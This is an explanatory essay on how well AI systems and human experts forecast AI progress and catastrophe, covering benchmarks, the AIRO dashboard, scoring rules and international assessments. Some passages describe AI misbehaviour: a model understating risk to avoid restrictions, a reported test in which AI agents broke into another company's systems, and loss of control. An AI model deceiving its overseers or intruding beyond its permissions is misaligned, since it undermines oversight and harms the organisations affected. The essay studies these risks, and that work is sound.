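*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning systems in an autumn 2025 tournament combined multiple answers.

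In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. FutureSearch's explanation listed several obstacles, including the 200 or more viruses that cause colds and people's reluctance to take preventive drugs for a mild illness. It presented them as a chain of requirements but gave no probability for any of them, so a reader who is more hopeful about vaccines can't recompute the 7%.

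### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The main evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the others from databases. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters modestly ahead (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, the institute thought the best systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

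Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares forecasters on a scale where someone who always answers 50% scores 50 and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61.

The superforecasters, however, answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated for two years. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

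The market questions also have a problem, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, recalculated the results and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price and none did reliably better. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price. It wouldn't have that help in forecasting AI catastrophe, because a bet on extinction can't pay out.

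Live competitions avoid the frozen baseline. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In the summer cup, an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck plays a large part with so few questions, and Preseen's system was in 40th place partway through the summer.

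Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the choice of bots matters a great deal, and organisers can identify the good ones only from their records on resolved questions.

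The best AI systems now seem roughly as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. As with superforecasters, this doesn't show whether they can accurately forecast the risk of a catastrophe in 2050.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, a public dashboard of risk forecasts made entirely by AI systems. It uses four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute allows one model per family and picks the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

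According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four. As in the LEAP survey, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute published these figures at the launch:

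| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 is therefore well below the other three. If one other model had also given 1.5%, the median would have been at most 4.5%.

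AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Deaths, illness or economic damage can each count towards a threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The models also forecast the risk if AI improved faster than expected. When each assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

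Readers can see which model gave which number, but a median of forecasts, human or machine, has no rationale of its own. This makes changes in it hard to interpret. Within weeks of the launch, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quoted an AI risk of less than 5% by 2050, while the risk from all causes was still 8.5%. The AI figure could have dropped because of news, a different choice of sources or chance variation between runs, and the headline figures don't show which.

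### Simulated panels

AIRO's models work separately. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) instead put simulated experts through the rounds of a Delphi study, as a cheap substitute for human panels like the one SaferAI struggled to recruit. The experts were five copies of a model, each given a different professional background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Another copy acted as the organiser.

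Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attack would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on a number they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

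Most of this accuracy came from knowing which agents were involved. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates had little or no useful relation to the true scores. A good forecaster should also do worse without evidence. But placing a known agent among similar ones is much easier than estimating harm from systems that don't exist yet. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

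Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. In the first, two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would develop working malware. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of five points, and the Opus panel differed from it by about 13. The two human panels differed from each other by almost 17 points, so matching one of them is only modest evidence of accuracy.

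The second was SaferAI's ransomware study, where the simulated panels again came close on probabilities but diverged on quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of ransom payments were also much too low. In the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the payment is $550,000. According to their explanations, four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the product of these numbers, $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

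The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts estimated 120. For 2300, the estimates from the GPT-5.1 and Opus panels differed by a factor of 2.6. Simulated panels thus agreed with humans best near known data and worst on distant extrapolations, which include forecasts of AI catastrophe.

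### Questions without a track record

AI companies can improve their AI forecasters by giving a model only old information, asking about events that have since happened, and adjusting the procedure until the answers get better. They can't do this for AI catastrophes because there haven't been any. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they also can't assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to other kinds.

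Conditional questions are one such kind. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Its researchers told Alexander that they expected AI systems to improve gradually at such questions and thought they were still behind top superforecasters. This is a reason for caution about AIRO's factor of 1.42, which is a conditional forecast.

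Governments usually need to know what effect a policy would have, which is harder still to forecast. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 4% risk of catastrophe if governments impose an emergency halt on AI training and 2% if they don't. The halt might itself raise the risk, or governments might impose one only after something has gone badly wrong. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success in the game would be encouraging, but AI policy doesn't have fixed rules as the game does.

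Forecasts of AI progress may be a weak point too. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. He counts this forecast as a failure. One surprise at 5% proves little, and some experts he mentions doubt that there is a general problem. If there is, AIRO's forecasts would have it too, because they depend on how capable AI becomes.

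### How many opinions there are

Adding AI forecasters doesn't necessarily add information, because they learn from much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models a question taken word for word from the AI Impacts survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older models did.

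If n forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and AIRO's four are equivalent to 1.6. The real correlation for AI catastrophe is unknown. Close agreement could mean that the models are all correct or that they share a mistake, and an observer can't tell which without outcomes.

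Giving copies of one model different personalities does very little to diversify their forecasts. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different experts simulated on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first, but by only 0.5 after they saw the group's answers. The same expert simulated on different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel of five compliance officers and analysts simulated on one model may therefore be little more than one forecaster, and its final agreement is almost no evidence of how certain the estimate is.

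### Written reasons and the number

AIRO does well on the first of the four tests because it defines its events. Outsiders will also be able to score its forecasts of smaller harms. The premises are the problem, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any number, and the procedure does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

There is little direct evidence on this for risk forecasts, and it is not reassuring. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the explanations in the ransomware study by 11 patterns of reasoning, such as starting from a baseline or pointing to a technical limit. These patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the task explained. This doesn't show that AI explanations are false, because the categories may be too crude and the analysis also included human experts'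 explanations. But knowing what kind of argument a forecaster made would give a reader little idea of the estimate.

In the study of 241 models, the models gave almost the same probability with no reasoning as with the maximum, although more reasoning raised the upper end of their ranges. This suggests that reasoning contributed little to the 10% estimate. The study's author thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. If he is right, most of their explanations left out the main reason for the number, since only 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

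AI forecasters allow a check that human forecasters don't. Suppose a model estimates a 2% risk, and its explanation is that strict rules will arrive in time. A critic can start a fresh copy of the model, instruct it to assume that no such rules arrive, and see whether the estimate rises. If it stays at 2%, the stated reason wasn't supporting the forecast. A rise is weaker evidence that the reason was supporting it, since the model may be responding to what the critic seems to expect. The explanations for the ransom question passed a check of this kind, because correcting the mistake found in them also corrected the estimates.

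The critic would have to run each version many times. In the study of 241 models, nearly half the variation among single answers came from chance differences between runs, and averaging five runs reduced that share to 15%. Even then, a reader can calculate how a new number would change the result of Carlsmith's chain, but has to run the model to see how a new sentence in the prompt changes its answer. Exact reruns also become impossible if a company withdraws the model.

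Harford raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. People who make forecasts together have to think through how events might unfold, and officials who read a number on a dashboard miss out on that thinking.

### AI systems judging the danger of AI

The AI companies that train these forecasting models have a commercial interest in how dangerous their products seem, and training affects the opinions a model expresses. More troubling, a system with goals of its own might understate the risk to avoid restrictions, and its forecasts would then be least reliable when the danger was greatest.

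So far the models don't appear to be playing down the risk. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times that of the LEAP experts. Among the 241 models, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risks. A typical model gave 7% at the cheap end of the market and 13.2% at the expensive end. These results are evidence against a simple bias towards reassurance, but a forecast can be higher than the experts' and still be too low. A company that wants its models to sound cautious could also train them to give high numbers.

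All four of AIRO's models come from two companies whose products are among those it assesses, so using models from more developers would help. But this would not remove a bias that every developer's models share. The institute could look for such a bias by comparing the models' forecasts of similar-sized disasters with and without AI as the cause. If the models were accurate about ordinary cyberattacks but repeatedly underestimated the probability of attacks by AI systems, that would be a reason to distrust their forecasts of larger disasters too.

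## Scoring past forecasts against outcomes

Researchers need outcomes to compare forecasts with to find out whether AI forecasters share a bias. There should be plenty for human forecasters, who have been predicting since the 1950s when machines will match human intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which indicated when this would happen. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if an author gave a range. He counted a survey of experts as one prediction and used the median date.

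They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. People seemed to choose a date about two decades away regardless of when they wrote or how much they knew.

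Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each author had reached their prediction. Its label, "expert authority", apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on an expert. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

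Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of predictor. The groups no longer looked alike. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

Even without the error, the study would have shown only whether different groups gave similar dates, not which group was more accurate. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and nobody could yet judge the later ones. A record like this makes people who predict early dates look worse than people who predict late ones, whoever turns out to be right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* draws the safer conclusion that when predictions differ by a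 century, many of them must be wrong, but the whole set may still be informative.

### The Brier score

Forecasters can build up a record much faster if they give probabilities for many events in the near future. The usual way to grade these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and an answer of 50% always gets 0.25. (Chang and colleagues' version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores are twice as large.) A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions.

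The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on what she says, and the second is zero only if she says what she believes, so exaggerating and hedging both make her expected score worse.

In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the result that AI went on to achieve, and AI experts gave 21.4%. If we treat the result as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters score (0.093 − 1)², or 0.82, and the experts score (0.214 − 1)², or 0.62. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group.

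The table applies the same calculation to the four AI results that the institute highlighted. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Score | Experts' probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
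| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

A score means little unless the reader knows when the forecast was made. On Metaculus, Barnett (2021) asked what the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset would be by 2025. The site shows a community forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%. This looks far better than anything in the tournament, but people could keep changing their answers until the question closed on 1 January 2025, when almost everything was known.

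The Brier score is also poor at distinguishing small probabilities. If the true chance of a disaster is 3% (the tournament experts' figure for extinction), a forecaster who says 0.38% (the superforecasters' figure) would on average score only 0.0007 worse than one who says 3%. A logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −log p when an event they gave probability p happens, distinguishes such forecasts better, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong.

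### The first results from the 2022 tournament

When the institute graded the tournament's questions in 2025, 38 of the 172 had known answers, including the four about AI. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, and the experts' error was larger. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were further off. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If so, their better record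 on AI is weaker evidence that they understood AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

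The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Scores based on 38 questions are noisy enough that the comparison could have missed a modest link, but for now the record gives no reason to prefer either extinction forecast, 3% or 0.38%, over the other.

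### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later survey drew on a group much more worried about AI. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part, mostly followers of the site. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

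| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
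| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench were easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's new o3 model raised the starting scores to 24% and 71.7% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Respondents would have predicted only $19 billion even if they had known the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple.

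Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later, so the survey does not support crediting this group's good record on benchmarks to its view that powerful AI is near. Someone who doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters can predict high scores and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

Three questions were more directly about danger. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how much its models could contribute to particular risks. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in the cyber rating, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many respondents doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would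 get by answering 50% each time. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models can do, so a forecaster who predicts them well may still be bad at predicting how many people will be harmed.

Todd made a wider comparison in October 2026, covering superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he later joined the LEAP panel. Some of the panel's forecasts already have outcomes to set beside them:

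| Measure | Forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's, on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | Not stated | 5.7% |
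| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion, for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18.

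Mathematics produced the largest errors. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast that would score 0.86 if the proof holds.

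Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he assumed that progress would partly return to the older, slower trend. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he would expect 10% to become 12%, although steady growth at the low end of the scale would double it to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected these errors.

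But the timing of Todd's review makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If AI passes a forecast for the end of 2026 in September, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, so his ranking of the groups is less reliable than his evidence that many particular forecasts were too low.

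The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and is the source of the figure Todd cites, progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At a constant pace in that range, measured from publication in April 2025, an event the scenario places in December 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought was extreme and that had serious errors in its timelines model.

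A single figure for pace leaves out large differences. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The scenario's most disputed claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and nearly correct forecasts for the years before then are only limited evidence for that claim.

Most of these graders had some connection to the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute graded its own tournament, and Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the AI Futures Project and with AI Digest, which ran the survey. These connections don't make the grades wrong, and others can repeat the work when forecasts are published, as Grace did with Armstrong and Sotala's data. But someone still has to choose the questions and decide how to combine the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent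 institutions systematically compare influential models' predictions with outcomes.

### From AI progress to AI risk

These results are only weak grounds for giving people who expected faster AI progress more say about the risk. The tournament's four AI results came largely from the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one, the product of the ratios between their probabilities. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are only about three to one. Epoch AI likewise found that scores on its survey's benchmarks tended to rise together.

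Those odds also concern AI progress, whereas the two groups disagreed mainly about harm. Rose Hadshar, a researcher writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and the experts put it at 6%. Earlier, without that assumption, the same superforecasters had put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and a similar group of experts had put it at 2%. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap only from a factor of about nine to a factor of six.

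Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to distant ones. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. On one of these questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. No comparable results will be available for forecasts to 2100 for a long time.

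*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are clear-cut, unlike real situations. A benchmark score is easy to look up, but judges might argue for years about whether AI caused a war or an epidemic.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For questions that resolve after 2030, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting how the superforecasters and experts would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It works best if the people being predicted are skilled and reason independently, because then the best way to predict their answer may be to work out the correct one. Participants also gave their own forecasts, which did not count towards these scores.

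Participants with high reciprocal scores forecast lower risk. The table compares all participants' median forecasts for 2100 with those of the top-scoring fifth.

| | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

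If people who predict their peers' forecasts well also judge distant risks well, readers should give more weight to the lower forecasts. Hadshar cites evidence that these people tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether this extends to long-range ones.

The pattern has other explanations. Superforecasters earned higher scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may already know each other's views. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with a low forecast would predict the superforecasters' answers well without any special insight into AI. There were also only five experts in the top-scoring group.

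*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on a different subject, found no such pattern. It compared how well experts predicted their own group's answers with their views on whether and when computers might have minds. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Skill at predicting colleagues therefore doesn't always go with a particular opinion, and the pattern in the tournament may reflect who took part.

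Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters a reason to make an effort when the outcome is distant, but it can't show who was right. Mixing the two purposes can also confuse respondents, as probably happened with LEAP's question about progress scenarios. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding separate questions that can be scored, so that readers can distinguish panellists' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

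## Joint assessments by scientists, governments and developers

In a joint assessment, the authors agree on a text that describes what the evidence supports and where they disagree. They don't have to settle on a probability, so people whose forecasts differ a hundredfold can sign the same document. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration, for example, could accept that nobody can guarantee AI will never cause a catastrophe, but that statement doesn't help a reader choose between their forecasts.

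### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for a shared review of the science. The second edition of that review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers what general-purpose AI can do, its newer risks and ways of managing them. More than 30 people wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept.

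The contributors hold very different views. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was in the writing group with Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model projects very fast progress. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio, who has final responsibility for it.

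Where contributors disagree, the text usually gives the arguments on each side without saying who holds which view or how many do, so "experts disagree" could mean an even split or a few dissenters. An exception is a pilot study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI progress that took six years, from 2018 to 2024, could soon take only two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

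For progress up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of supervision.
- **Progress slows.** AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but struggles to learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people giving general directions.
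- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though it still lags in most physical work.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement on which is most likely. A risk forecaster still needs a probability for each, because the estimated risk depends on the scenario. The LEAP experts' probability of catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

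Because the report states its inputs, readers can check some of them. The compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 according to one passage, and about 3,000-fold according to another. Both figures appear to come from the same trend of fivefold annual growth, the first over three years and the second over five.

Some of the forecasts already look too low. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath. A UN report published five months later gave a top score of 88% on a set that also included harder problems.

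The executive summary gives no probability of catastrophe. It says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control for good but are improving in relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared for serious harm.

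A rough probability would make this dilemma easier to resolve. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The precaution pays for itself if the annual chance of the disaster is otherwise above 2%. The government can decide without conclusive evidence, but it needs to know whether the risk is closer to 0.2% or 20%, and the word "plausible" could describe either.

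### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It has published two assessments so far, a preliminary report in July 2026 and a short brief in September. It plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

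The preliminary report covers health, education, jobs and human rights as well as safety. Its members affirm a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement protects the panel from accusations of alarmism but tends to favour cautious wording. On the largest risks, the executive summary says that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. Neither statement gives a probability, so even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could agree with both.

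The panel's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns a July test in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel said that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take its uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

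The International AI Safety Report had said in February that current systems could not pose such a risk, but it defined loss of control more narrowly than the UN panel did. In the February report, the term means that nobody controls the AI and there is no clear way to regain control. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so an incident that people eventually end could qualify. Scientific opinion may therefore have changed less than the two conclusions suggest.

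### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Later in 2026, 22 authors from universities, companies and policy institutes addressed a narrower question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They agree on four main claims:

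1. AI will do much more of the work of AI research within a few years, and people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously.
2. This could start an intelligence explosion through better software alone, without more or better chips.
3. An explosion could bring benefits sooner, but it could also leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human control of AI and let a few people or states gain too much power.
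4. Governments should require more information from AI companies and prepare now.

The authors don't claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, and they give no overall probability. They call the evidence "preliminary" and "mixed", and qualify most of their conclusions with "could". The abstract is bolder than the main text on one point, saying that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years. The authors also concede that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to tell when one has begun. Press coverage can leave out these qualifications. The Brazilian magazine Exame ran a headline saying that AI's pace could become uncontrollable in the coming years, whereas the paper treats loss of control as one possible result of an explosion that may never happen.

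The paper's most specific date is mid-2028, by which time "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate research projects lasting months. According to an endnote, these extrapolations extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. The table shows how much the claim depends on that pace. It starts from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and again assumes that the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%.

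| Doubling time | Task length in June 2028, 50% success | Task length in June 2028, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nearly 4 years | About a year |
| 4 months | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| 7 months | 5 weeks | 6 working days |

The extrapolation still supports the claim if the doubling time lengthens to four months, but not if it returns to seven. As with the earlier projections from METR's data, all of the projected task lengths are far beyond what METR's test can measure.

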